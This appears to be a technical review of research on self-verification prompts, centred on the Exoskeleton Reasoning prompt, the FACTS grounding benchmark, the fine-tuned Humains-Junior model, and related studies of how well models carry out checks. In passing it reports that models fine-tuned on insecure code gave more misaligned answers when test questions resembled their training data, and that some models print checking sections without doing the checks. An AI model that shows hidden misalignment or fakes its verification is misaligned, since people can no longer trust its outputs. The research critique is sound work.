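Yaron and colleagues report p < 0.001 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 2.6 points on 100 questions, yet they call Phi-3.5-mini's larger gain on 500 questions non-significant. Claude's scores correspond to 236 passes out of 300 verdicts without the prompt and 244 with it. The p-value would be lowest if eight different questions each gained one verdict and no question lost any. A standard two-sided paired test would then give 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008, so a single run of these 100 questions could not have produced p < 0.001.

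GPT-4o-mini shows how unstable such small tests are. The team reported its results at four sample sizes:

| Questions | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 73.3% | +3.3 |
| 20 | 73.3% | 66.7% | −6.6 |
| 50 | 57.3% | 67.3% | +10.0 |
| 100 | 67.3% | 62.3% | −5.0 |

The effect changes sign each time the sample grows. If the larger samples include the same answers as the smaller ones, the prompt raised the score by 10 points on the first 50 questions and lowered it by 20 on the next 50. Elsewhere in the paper, Yaron and colleagues give the effect at 100 questions as +1.0 instead of −5.0. They describe the fall as "severe degradation" caused by non-compliance, but these numbers don't show that the prompt made GPT-4o-mini any worse.

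Phi-3.5-mini has the most reliable result of the six because it answered five times as many questions. Its 95% range runs from about −0.4 to +7.4 points, so the prompt may have had no effect on this small model or may have helped it as much as it seemed to help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Differences in examples, baselines and judges

The best evidence for a difference between frontier and small models is the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their changes differ by 16.8 points. The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 12 points for such a difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, GPT-4o's prompt included all three worked examples, while GPT-4o-mini's included only the one about London, in which the document gives a false capital. The missing examples, about Germany and coffee, deal with incomplete documents and mistaken questions, so they are closer to the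 cot and Spain questions than the London example is.

Yaron and colleagues explain that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed three examples to carry out the steps reliably. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier models can follow the prompt without help and small ones can't. GPT-4o-mini might also have needed three examples, but they report no run that gave it three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose with the London example alone, so one example may be enough for some models.

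GPT-4o's gain also depends on the starting score. The main table uses 73.5%, which matches its score on 500 questions. An appendix gives 74.0% for the first 100, which would reduce the gain to 11.3 points. An earlier panel of judges, the same three models that Jacovi and colleagues used, gave GPT-4o 78% on 100 questions. The choice of judges may therefore change a score about as much as the prompt seemed to change most models' scores.

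The earlier panel offers some support for the effect on GPT-4o, whose score rose from 78% to 91% with three to five examples and a prompt tailored to the model. Similar gains under two panels make it less likely that the improvement was luck. But the team doesn't say which questions it used to tailor the prompt, and if it used the test questions, the 91% is probably too high.

GPT-4o was also one of the judges of its own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers about 3 points higher, on average, than those of other models. This bias should mostly cancel out here, because GPT-4o judged its own work both with and without the prompt. But a judge's preference for answers laid out as an analysis and a response would favor the prompted answers, since only they have that layout. Yaron and colleagues publish each judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's plain answers but not on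 its prompted ones, so it is unclear whether all three judges rated the prompted answers higher. They promised to grade the 500-question comparison again with another model replacing GPT-4o as a judge, but the paper doesn't include those results.

### Three kinds of instruction in one prompt

Even if GPT-4o's gain is real, it may not come from self-checking. The Exoskeleton prompt tells a model to follow the document, state what it leaves out, and look for mismatches before answering. Any of these instructions could raise a FACTS score by itself. The benchmark already tells the model to use only the document, but the Exoskeleton prompt repeats this several times and illustrates it with an extreme case. Stating what is missing helps because the model then guesses less, which leaves fewer claims that can fail.

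Shorter answers could have the same effect. The prompt includes instructions to keep the analysis brief and avoid lists, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an unsupported one. Yaron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how long or informative the answers were. They report that more than 99% of answers from GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model addressed the request, but the disqualification rule is lenient enough that an answer about cots can pass without naming one.

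The checking part of the prompt is also narrower than the paper's description of it. Yaron and colleagues write that the model tests claims against the document and keeps only those that pass. But the printed instructions have the model compare the document with the question before it has made any claims, and they don't include a step for checking the finished response sentence by sentence. This kind of check could catch a false assumption in the question, as it did with the cots, but it would be less likely to catch a wrong figure in the middle of a summary.

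No test in the study measures the effect of the check alone. The team varied whether a model had extra training and whether it got the whole prompt, but never removed just one part of the prompt. A better experiment would compare the full prompt with one that has the same rules and examples but no analysis. It would also include a version with an "Analysis" heading but no useful task under it, because İşcan found that headings alone could account for the gains from a self-criticism prompt in programming.

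Jacovi and colleagues tested something close to an isolated check, but for judging answers instead of writing them. In one version of their procedure, the judge labeled each sentence of an answer as supported or unsupported, and another version added a double-check. With the double-check, GPT-4o passed 18% of the ungrounded answers instead of 32%, but it failed 39% of the grounded ones instead of 17%. Its overall agreement with human raters fell from 81% to 64%, and agreement also fell by about 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The extra check made the judges stricter but no better at telling grounded answers from ungrounded ones, much as fault-finding prompts did in the review experiments by Yang and colleagues.

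Writing more before answering doesn't guarantee better grounding either. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, had the lowest scores on the original leaderboard, at about 62% each. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 78.8%. The models differ in other ways too, but the result makes it less likely that extra writing alone produced GPT-4o's gain.

### Newer scores and the lack of a replication

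The study's scores come from an older, more lenient version of the benchmark. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version with the same questions but a revised judging prompt and different judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on it, compared with 88.3% in the study by Yaron and colleagues. This was still the best grounding score among the 15 models listed, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

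Stricter judging probably explains most of the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Cheng and colleagues compared the old and new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their precision and recall figures imply that GPT-4o, with the original judging prompt, passed about 71% of the ungrounded answers. Of the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 51% and GPT-5 about 32%. The 93.3% that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached with the Exoskeleton prompt therefore can't be compared with the newer scores, and nobody knows how much of its 5-point gain would remain under the stricter judges.

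No independent team appears to have published a replication of the prompt-only results, on these models or newer ones. A replication would not be difficult, since the prompt and 860 of the questions are public. Using all 860 would shrink the margin of error on each model's change from about 9 points to about 3. That would be enough to confirm or rule out an effect as large as the one reported for GPT-4o, and to show whether GPT-4o-mini really does worse with the same three examples.

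## Training a small model to follow the checking prompt

The Exoskeleton prompt raised Phi-3.5-mini's FACTS score by only 3.5 points, which could have been chance. Yaron and colleagues suspected that the model was too poor at following instructions to carry out the check, so they trained it on conversations in which stronger models had used the same checking format. The trained model, Humains-Junior, scored 17.7 points higher with the prompt than without it. They concluded that failure to follow the protocol, rather than missing knowledge, holds small models back.

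### What the model learned from

The training data was 300 million tokens of conversations between customers and the company's AI agents. The agents helped drivers with navigation and car faults, gave technical support, recommended products, collected debts and guided new users through set-up. Frontier models using Exoskeleton Reasoning ran these agents, so Phi-3.5-mini learned to imitate their checks as well as the rest of how they answered. A second, much smaller round of training adjusted about 0.01% of the parameters to teach the model to give its name as Humains-Junior.

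Yaron and colleagues say they used no FACTS questions and no datasets of questions about documents, and that a review of 1,000 random samples found no overlap with the benchmark. But on the model card for Humains-Junior, they list "document-question-answer triplets" among the training data. The two statements may differ only in wording, since a customer-service agent often answers from a company's product information. Still, the model was probably trained to some extent to answer from supplied text, the skill that FACTS tests.

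### One large gain in four conditions

The team ran the original and trained models on the same 500 questions, with and without the prompt. Both models got the version with one worked example, and the same three AI judges graded the answers.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Effect of the prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.0% | 58.5% | +3.5 |
| Humains-Junior | 55.0% | 72.7% | +17.7 |
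| Effect of training, in points | 0.0 | +14.2 | |

If training and the prompt worked independently, their effects would add up, and the trained model would score 55.0 + 0.0 + 3.5 = 58.5% with the prompt. It scored 72.7%. The difference is called the interaction, and it measures how much more the prompt did for the trained model than for the untrained one:

(72.7 − 55.0) − (58.5 − 55.0) = 14.2 points

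Yaron and colleagues don't give a margin of error for this figure. Their other results suggest that each effect of the prompt has a standard error of about 2 points. If so, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% range of roughly 9 to 20 points, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

They instead describe the result as a "5.1×" amplification, which is the gain from training and prompt together (17.7 points) divided by the sum of their separate gains (3.5 points). This ratio is much less stable than the interaction because the divisor is so uncertain. If the prompt's true effect on the untrained model were 7.4 points, the top of its 95% range, the ratio would be 2.4. If the true effect were zero, the ratio would be undefined.

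The finding that training alone added nothing also has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The two models got the same score to a tenth of a point, which is slightly odd, because even equally accurate models would do that only about one time in 50. It may well be a coincidence, but the argument about knowledge depends on this comparison, so it would be worth repeating. Anyone can do so, because the weights of both models and the questions are public.

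The averages Yaron and colleagues print don't support their further claim that the prompt made the trained model's performance 25% less variable. They base the claim on running averages as the number of questions grew, and report standard deviations of 3.2 points without the prompt and 2.4 with it. But the eight averages they print for the prompted runs have a standard deviation of about 3.5.

### How it compares with GPT-4o

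Humains-Junior scored 72.7%, close to GPT-4o's 73.5% on the same questions. A small difference doesn't prove that two models are equally good, so Yaron and colleagues used an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would ignore and check whether the 90% confidence interval stays within it. The interval ran from 2.5 points in favor of Humains-Junior to 4.1 points in favor of GPT-4o, so the models count as equivalent within 5 points but not within 3. The team justified the 5-point limit partly by the difference between GPT-4o's scores in two of their own runs, which means they did at least some of this reasoning after seeing results.

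The average hides the judges' opposite preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored GPT-4o by 12.6 points and GPT-4o favored Humains-Junior by 8.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.6-point preference for Humains-Junior could be chance. Yaron and colleagues argue that these biases cancel out, which they say shows the value of a panel, but opposite biases don't necessarily average out to the right answer. The near tie also depends on which judges are included. Without Claude, Humains-Junior would lead by 5.1 points, and without GPT-4o as a judge, GPT-4o would lead by 5.5.

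Humains-Junior had the checking prompt when it caught up with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did not. With the prompt and three worked examples, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first 100 questions, compared with 75.3% for Humains-Junior. The small model's result is still impressive, since it has 3.8 billion parameters and costs about one nineteenth as much to run as GPT-4o at cloud prices.

### The case for compliance

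The results support the argument that compliance was the bottleneck. Only the trained model with the prompt did well, as we would expect if training had taught it to carry out the steps. Training did not raise the model's score without the prompt, which it should have done if the model had learned facts that helped with these questions. The untrained model also gained less from the prompt than it should have if reading the instructions were enough. Conversations about car faults and unpaid debts were unlikely to teach the model facts about medicine or law, which the documents supplied anyway.

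There is independent evidence that small models can be able to do a task and still not do what they are told. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes school reading questions with four options, and asked for either the correct option or an incorrect one. When asked for an incorrect option, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct one on 96% of the questions it could normally answer. The 27-billion-parameter model did so on 4%. Comparing a question with a document first also goes against a model's usual behavior of answering at once, so a model as small as Phi-3.5-mini might well skip it.

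Training can improve compliance in a model of about this size. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) had models follow procedures that called for software tools in a set order, and a program scored each run by comparing the log of tool calls with the rules. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using this score as the largest part of its reward. On types of procedure that the model had not seen in training, compliance rose by 17.5 points and accuracy by 38 points. They also rewarded correct answers, so better compliance may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

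Yaron and colleagues have no such score and never report how often either model performed the check, so readers can only infer compliance from the results. Counting headings wouldn't have shown whether the models complied, since Yin found that models can print them without checking anything.

One of the published answers suggests that Humains-Junior doesn't always check. A user asked when to test for leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, "in dogs specifically". Even with the prompt, the model included signs of the disease in cattle, sheep and horses, and all three judges failed the answer. Comparing the question with the document should have caught this. The published answer has no analysis and uses bullet points, which the prompt forbids, although the team may have edited it for publication.

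Evidence from a second model is incomplete. Yaron and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini in the same way, and it scored 72.7% with the prompt on 500 questions. They report a 5.4-point gain over the untrained model, but that model's 67.3% comes from only 100 questions. More importantly, they never tested the trained model without the prompt. They acknowledge this in their limitations, yet elsewhere they say that the prompt improved on the trained model's unprompted answers. If training alone raised the score to about 73%, the prompt added nothing. Nobody outside the company can check this because the trained model isn't public.

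### Other explanations for the gain

Humains-Junior may have learned a way of answering that it uses only when it sees the format from its training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a strong effect of this kind by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths solutions written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they removed the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish, but it often still wrote in capitals. Similarly, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the test questions resembled their training data.

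This weakens the inference from the two scores of 55.0%. Yaron and colleagues don't say whether the training conversations included the checking prompt. If they did, the model could have learned habits from the stronger models, such as reading closely or avoiding guesses, and tied them to that prompt. A test without the prompt wouldn't reveal them. The experiments by Tan and colleagues concern style and harmful behavior, so they don't prove that a reading skill can depend on a prompt. But the idea fits the advice on the model card, where Yaron and colleagues tell users to keep the structured prompt if they want fewer hallucinations and warn that the model's awareness of its own identity varies with the prompt format.

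The plain FACTS prompt is a problem for the broader version of the compliance argument, that small models follow instructions badly in general. The prompt already tells the model to use only the document. Yaron and colleagues report that training improved Humains-Junior's results by 20% on IFEval, which tests whether models obey instructions about things like length and format. If the model had become better at following instructions in general, it should have obeyed the plain prompt better too, but its score with that prompt didn't change. They could reasonably reply that they mean compliance with this particular protocol, but then it is hard to distinguish a model that follows the protocol from one that has learned a style the protocol triggers.

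Humains-Junior's gain, like GPT-4o's, may also come from shorter or more cautious answers. The model may have learned to answer this way from customer service, where a vague reply is often safer than a wrong one. Because Yaron and colleagues did not measure changes in length or caution, they warn readers to treat 72.7% as precision on attempted answers. Fewer unsupported claims would still be an improvement, but the model could make fewer by saying less rather than checking more.

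Imitating stronger models could also have made Humains-Junior a better reader. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that training on text full of checks can help without improving the checks. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths solutions that reached an answer and then rechecked it, with up to six answers per solution, while keeping the amount of training text the same. Training on solutions with six answers instead of one raised scores by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and rechecking contributed only 0.3 points. Unlike those models, Humains-Junior improved only with the prompt, so this explanation works only if its better reading depended on the format.

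In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model trained to judge its own solutions became better at finding and correcting errors as it reasoned than one trained only to solve problems. Humains-Junior's training could also have improved its checking, but we can't tell from its score alone.

A model can learn to give the right verdict without performing the check that researchers expect. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reject claims that the evidence did not support. When told to act on a flawed analysis, the untrained model refused in 10 of 40 responses, and the trained model refused in all 40. The trained model wrongly refused only about 1% of sound claims, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. Yet almost no responses contained a check by calculation. The trained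 model did name the specific flaw in each analysis, so it may have examined the argument in a way that this measure did not capture. All the ratings came from AI models.

### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test would be to have raters read the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could record whether each answer contained an analysis, and whether that analysis correctly identified a mismatch between question and document. Planting known mismatches would make the second judgment easier. If the main obstacle is that the small model doesn't follow the prompt, untrained Phi-3.5-mini should rarely complete the check, Humains-Junior should usually complete it, and the gains should be largest on questions where there was a mismatch to find. If the untrained model often wrote a sound analysis, the problem would instead be that it ignored the analysis in its response.

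Giving Humains-Junior an "Analysis" heading with no useful task under it would test whether the layout alone produces the gain. The untrained models need the same control. A score near 72.7% would suggest that the headings bring out a learned style. A second test would keep the check but change its wording and layout. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test on models trained to produce random numbers that follow a stated distribution. Those models kept their gains under every rewording of the prompt, including one that added a sentence about the weather at the start. If Humains-Junior also kept its gain, a familiar format would be a less likely explanation.

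Researchers could also train Phi-3.5-mini on the same customer conversations with the analyses removed. The training data would still show how stronger models answer customers, but not how they check. If the resulting model did as well with the prompt as Humains-Junior, learning to check could not explain the gain. Removing the analyses would be safer than shuffling them between conversations, because shuffling could damage the model. Yin's comparison model, trained on claims paired with the wrong answers, rejected 91% of sound claims and so was not a neutral baseline.

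None of these tests would show whether compliance matters more than knowledge in other tasks. FACTS gives the model a document containing the facts, so missing knowledge is unlikely to limit its score. To compare the effects of compliance and knowledge, researchers would need to repeat the four conditions with questions that the model must answer from memory.

Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, tested similar conditions on recall of law. GPT-4.1 answered 39.0% of the questions correctly with neither training nor a self-check, 41.6% with the self-check, 46.8% with training on past exams, and 49.4% with both. The self-check added 2.6 percentage points with or without training, which is only two questions if the exam had about 77, as the percentages imply. On the exam's official 175-point scale, the self-check added 8.0 points without training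 and 2.4 with it. Shin trained the model to answer exam questions, not to check its answers, and GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than Phi-3.5-mini. The results therefore don't contradict those for Humains-Junior, but in this case training helped without a checking prompt and did not make the prompt work any better.

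## A verification protocol given to five sizes of one model

Yaron and colleagues could only infer from scores whether small models carried out the checking prompt. In a November 2026 study, Yin counted how often five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct family did so. The models have 0.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Because they come from one family, size is more likely to explain differences between them than differences between models from different families, such as GPT-4o and Phi-3.5-mini.

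### Six tasks and four prompts

In three of the six tasks, the model evaluates a report that draws a bad conclusion from its data. In one, the makers of an app sent a satisfaction survey to all 1,000,000 registered users, got 3,214 replies with an average score of 4.6 out of 5, and announced that satisfaction was extremely high. But 89% of the people who replied used the app every day, compared with 22% of all users, so the score mostly reflects the opinions of daily users. In another, a shop wants to advertise pet food to everyone because customers who buy it spend more, although customers with pets also have higher incomes. In the third, consultants draw lessons about success from 200 startups that all succeeded.

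The other three tasks are requests that leave out the necessary facts, such as "My model performs poorly. How do you think I should improve it?"

Yin tried each task with four sets of standing instructions. The baseline only told the model to complete the task and give a conclusion. The seven-step protocol told it to state its claim, predict the result, work step by step, audit the data, verify key results by another method, state the limits of its conclusion and flag anything untested. A longer version of the protocol also told it to say what information was missing, ask for it, and make no judgment until it arrived. The fourth set omitted the protocol and told the model to say whether it had enough information, and to refuse to judge if it did not. Each model answered every task five times under each set of instructions, for a total of 600 responses.

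### What counted as an executed check

Two AI models, DeepSeek and Doubao, rated the responses without seeing which model or prompt had produced them. They recorded headings and checks separately. A response got credit for headings if it had a section on predictions or on the limits of its conclusion. It got credit for a check only if it contained a test that had been carried out, such as a recalculation under different assumptions, a simulation or a numerical test of the method. Pointing out a flaw, proposing a test or repeating the report's figures did not count.

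For the survey, a model could test how much the skewed sample matters. (This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the study.) Suppose the less frequent users who replied gave an average score of 3.0. The daily users must then have averaged about 4.8, because:

0.89 × 4.8 + 0.11 × 3.0 ≈ 4.6

If each group had its true share of the app's users, the average would be:

0.22 × 4.8 + 0.78 × 3.0 ≈ 3.4

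Under that assumption, the announced score is more than a point too high.

### Headings in every response, checks in almost none

The table covers the three flawed reports and the four models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, which gives 60 responses per prompt.

| Prompt | Responses with headings | Responses with an executed check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven-step protocol | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
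| Protocol with rules for missing information | 60 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Instruction to declare insufficiency | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The protocol changed how the responses looked, but the models executed no more checks than they did without it. They executed five checks with the longer version, but the difference between five and one could easily be chance (p is about 0.2). The longer version's additional rules should also make no difference when the information is sufficient. The 0.5B model printed no headings under the protocol and executed no checks with any prompt.

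The one protocol response that passed was not a good check. The 14B model assumed a standard deviation of 1 for the survey scores and calculated that the true average lay between 4.568 and 4.632. Its own formula gives a margin of about 0.035, not the 0.032 it reported. Even the correct margin would account only for random variation, not for the skewed sample.

The same model wrote a better answer about the startups, although it did not pass. The model noticed that 3% of the successful founders lacked the experience that the consultants called essential and that 6% had not used the recommended strategy, and it said the study should have included failed startups. The criticism was sound, but the raters gave it no credit for a check because the model had not calculated or tested anything new.

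The criterion therefore measures one demanding kind of checking, not good judgment in general. A reader can see what is wrong with a study of successful startups without calculating anything. All seven executed checks came from the survey, which may be the task best suited to calculation. The count of 1 in 60 doesn't mean the models missed the flaw in the other 59 responses.

The baseline already asked the model to evaluate the claim at the end of each task, so it was less neutral than it looks. Yin measured the effect of such a question in the study that trained a 14B model to reject unsupported claims. The untrained version refused only a quarter of the time when told to act on a flawed analysis, but it rejected the claim in 75–85% of responses when asked whether it held. A single plain question therefore seems to have a large effect, and the protocol had to improve on a prompt that already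 included one. Its failure to add checks is evidence against the extra steps, but it doesn't show that asking a model to evaluate a claim is ineffective.

The training study also included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model rejected only 10% of the claims it was told to act on and carried out almost no checks. But the raters in that study saw only the final part of each response, so they would have missed any check in the reasoning.

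Even for the protocol, the exact count depends on the raters. DeepSeek first found a check in six of the 60 protocol responses and Doubao in only one, and a review of their disagreements settled on one. Even six would be few, given that all 60 responses had headings. A bigger problem is that all 60 answer the same three questions, so the result may not hold for other tasks. The models also date from 2024, and Yin ran the largest in a compressed form, which may have weakened it.

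### Asking for information and then answering without it

Yin used the three requests with missing facts to measure whether a model followed the rule against judging too soon. When the model asked for more information, a program sent a fixed reply saying that the user had nothing to add and that the model should finish the task with the available data. A response passed only if the model kept asking and gave no substantive answer.

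With the rules for missing information, the 7B model passed in 11 of 15 cases, the 14B model in none and the 32B model in 5. Before the experiment, Yin had predicted that the pass rate would jump from at most 40% in models up to 7B to at least 70% at 32B. Instead, the biggest change between neighboring sizes was the fall from 7B to 14B, which is too large to be chance in repeated answers to these three requests (p = 0.00005). The rise from 14B to 32B is less certain (p = 0.04, or 0.08 after correcting for three comparisons).

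In all 12 cases where the program sent its reply, the 14B model had followed the rule by asking for the missing facts. After the user told it to go ahead, it gave analysis or advice without them. This is hard to read as a failure to follow instructions, because the user's instruction conflicted with the rule. General advice on improving a poorly performing model would also be reasonable to offer someone who can't supply details.

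Holding out is not a clear sign of ability either. The 0.5B model, which had ignored the protocol's headings, passed in 9 cases according to one rater and 7 according to the other. The raters disagreed widely on the 3B model, with one counting 7 passes and the other 1.

### Obeying an instruction that goes against habit

In their July 2026 study, Farajidizaji and Raina used much simpler instructions to separate two abilities: doing a task and obeying an unusual request about it. Besides asking Qwen3.5 models for wrong options in multiple-choice questions, they asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment and for twice the answer to a maths problem. They calculated a failure rate from the questions that the model could normally answer:

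failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

The table shows the failure rates on four of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. On school reading, for example, the 0.8B model failed about 964 of the 1,007 questions it could normally answer, or 96%. Its score on the reading test alone would not have shown this.

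| Model size | School reading | School science | Financial sentiment | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 96% | 80% | 98% | 61% |
| 2B | 98% | 92% | 94% | 24% |
| 4B | 81% | 36% | 33% | 25% |
| 9B | 25% | 20% | 57% | 4% |
| 27B | 4% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Larger models followed the protocol far more often, but compliance did not rise with every increase in size. On financial sentiment, the 9B model failed more often than the 4B model, and its failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. At that size, compliance could depend almost entirely on how the request was worded.

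The maths rates probably overstate how often the small models followed the instruction. A response counted as a failure only if it repeated the original answer, so a model that tried to double the number and got it wrong counted as a success. On multiple-choice and sentiment questions, the researchers turned off the model's reasoning mode and took its answer from the first token. The model therefore had to identify the right answer and switch to another without writing out any steps. Some small models may have failed because they couldn't do both at once, rather than because they ignored the instruction.

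Size made a large difference here, whereas Yin's 32B model ran no more checks under the protocol than the 3B one. The two model families differ, but so do the tasks. An instruction to pick a wrong option specifies exactly what to produce, while a model told to "verify independently" has to invent a suitable test and then carry it out.

### A threefold gain in self-correction

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) reported much better results from a structured prompt, with a threefold increase in successful self-correction in tests of two 8-billion-parameter models. The prompt, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their own thinking, asks the model to plan its approach, monitor its work for errors and evaluate the result.

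That figure comes from only one of the models, Qwen3-8B, which is a reasoning model. Volunteers read 580 pairs of its answers to school maths and commonsense questions. One answer in each pair came from the structured prompt and the other from one of three simpler prompts. The volunteers noted any errors and whether the model found and fixed them.

| Prompt | Answers with an error | Error correctly diagnosed | Answer improved |
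|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 24 | 14 (58%) | 12 (50%) |
| Direct answer | 20 | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) |
| Step by step | 12 | 4 (33%) | 3 (25%) |
| "Zero-shot" | 11 | 3 (27%) | 3 (27%) |
| All three simpler prompts | 43 | 12 (28%) | 7 (16%) |

The threefold gain is the difference between 50% and 16%. The absolute numbers are 12 and 7 improved answers, out of 580 each. A difference in rates this large is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.005), but the comparison favors the structured prompt. Almost half of the 43 errors came from the direct-answer prompt, which was meant to produce answers without intermediate steps and so leaves a model little room to correct itself. Against the step-by-step prompt, the improvement is twofold and is based on 12 of 24 errors compared with 3 of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper doesn't explain how its "zero-shot" prompt differed from the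 direct one.

The volunteers also seem to have missed many errors. They found errors in only 4% of the structured answers they read, while automatic scoring marked 8% of Qwen's structured answers wrong on the maths test and 17% on the commonsense test. Unless their sample was unusually easy, they missed at least half of the errors. They also judged the structured answers more trustworthy in 84% of pairs, excluding ties. They did not know which prompt had produced each answer, but they could see the planning and monitoring sections, and may have trusted the structured answers partly because the layout looked careful.

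Accuracy on the full tests barely changed. Qwen3-8B got 91.7% on school maths with both the direct and the structured prompt. On the commonsense test, where the model had to review an earlier answer, it got 82.6% with the structured prompt and 82.2% with the step-by-step one. If the structured prompt really tripled successful repairs, either there were too few errors for the repairs to affect overall accuracy or the prompt caused other errors that cancelled the benefit.

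The other model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model, and its school maths score fell from 80.7% with the direct prompt to 69.6% with the structured one. Elenjical and colleagues suggest it lost track of the maths while trying to satisfy the format. On the commonsense review, the structured prompt raised its score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 75.0%. A small model can therefore benefit from a request to review an answer but do worse when the request includes a list of phases.

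The volunteers' ratings add to Yin's count by showing whether the model found the actual mistake. Qwen3-8B did so in 14 of 24 cases with the structured prompt. A model of this size can carry out a useful check, at least if it has been trained as a reasoning model, but the evidence that the prompt makes it do so more often is weak.

### Form and execution

A model can print the sections a checking prompt asks for without doing the work they describe. In Yin's experiment, models with 3 billion or more parameters fully complied with the requested format, but the 32-billion-parameter model still rarely did the work. This supports the idea that models often fail to carry out a checking prompt, but not that the problem is confined to small models or that a larger model from the same family will solve it.

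The same gap appears in simpler tasks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on lists of sums to carry out in order, each using earlier results. Of the responses that displayed the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step right. Some models restated the procedure without calculating anything, while others attempted the sums but made mistakes. The length of Yin's protocol is probably not the main obstacle, though. Models that showed their work completed, on average, 89% of the steps before their first error on lists of five sums, compared with 28% on lists of 95.

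Models seem much more likely to run a check when it is clear exactly what to do. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave two models a table with a missing value that could change the answer, and a tool that could look it up in one call. Qwen3-32B used the tool in 469 of 512 responses, and Gemma 4 31B used it in all 512. In 33 responses, Qwen gave a definite answer without looking up the value. Bronder resumed each of these from the point where the model had answered. When the tool supplied a value that undermined the answer, the model withdrew its answer all 33 times. When the tool returned a message of the same length and format but with no value, the model never withdrew its answer, so the extra turn alone had no effect.

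Reminders can also prompt newer models to run checks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied seven 2026 coding models that could run commands in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026). Without reminders, the models ran a recognizable check after 6–14% of the turns in which they edited files. When a user message after an edit reminded them to check, they did so within two turns 58–72% of the time. The two figures cover different time windows, but the gap is wide. The concrete request may not be the only reason these models checked more often than Yin's did, because they are also newer and more capable than Qwen2.5.

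More checking did not reliably produce better work. The reminders raised average accuracy by 5.4 points on one coding benchmark and lowered it by 0.3 on another. The models sometimes checked the wrong thing. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that its document compiled but missed that it had replaced words in ways the task did not allow. In another, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its database query returned the right results but not that it ran fast enough, which the task also required.

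## Reporting confidence at every step: noticing an error and repairing it

Yin's protocol required models to invent their own checks. Asking for a confidence figure is much simpler, since the model only has to write a number after each step. In October 2026, Theron tested whether that number falls when the model makes a mistake and, separately, whether a low number leads the model to correct the mistake.

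### Finding the first mistake

Theron used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. Each model made eight attempts at each of 400 or 550 maths problems, 15,200 in all. After every step, the model reported its confidence in that step as a percentage, and gave a second percentage, the "on-track" figure, for everything up to that point. Theron kept only the problems that a model got right in 15% to 85% of its attempts. This left 3,873 attempts, of which 2,017 contained a mistake.

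Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, located the first mistake in each attempt. It had the reference solution, and Theron removed the percentages so that they couldn't influence it. Its instructions were not to count a step as a mistake if it followed correctly from an earlier wrong result.

To validate this judge, Theron gave it 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the first error. The judge found the exact step in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It wrongly reported an error in 3 of the 100 error-free ones. Theron also marked 30 attempts from the experiment by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 28. This check is limited because all 30 attempts had wrong answers and came from only Qwen and Llama. Small errors in locating the mistake shouldn't affect the main result, though, because confidence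 was about as high on the steps just before and after it.

### Confidence that hardly moved

| Model | Attempts in the requested format | On-track confidence at the first mistake | On-track confidence in sound solutions | Mistakes with a fall of at least 10 points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 7 of 429 (1.6%) | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 48 of 551 (8.7%) | 0.561 |
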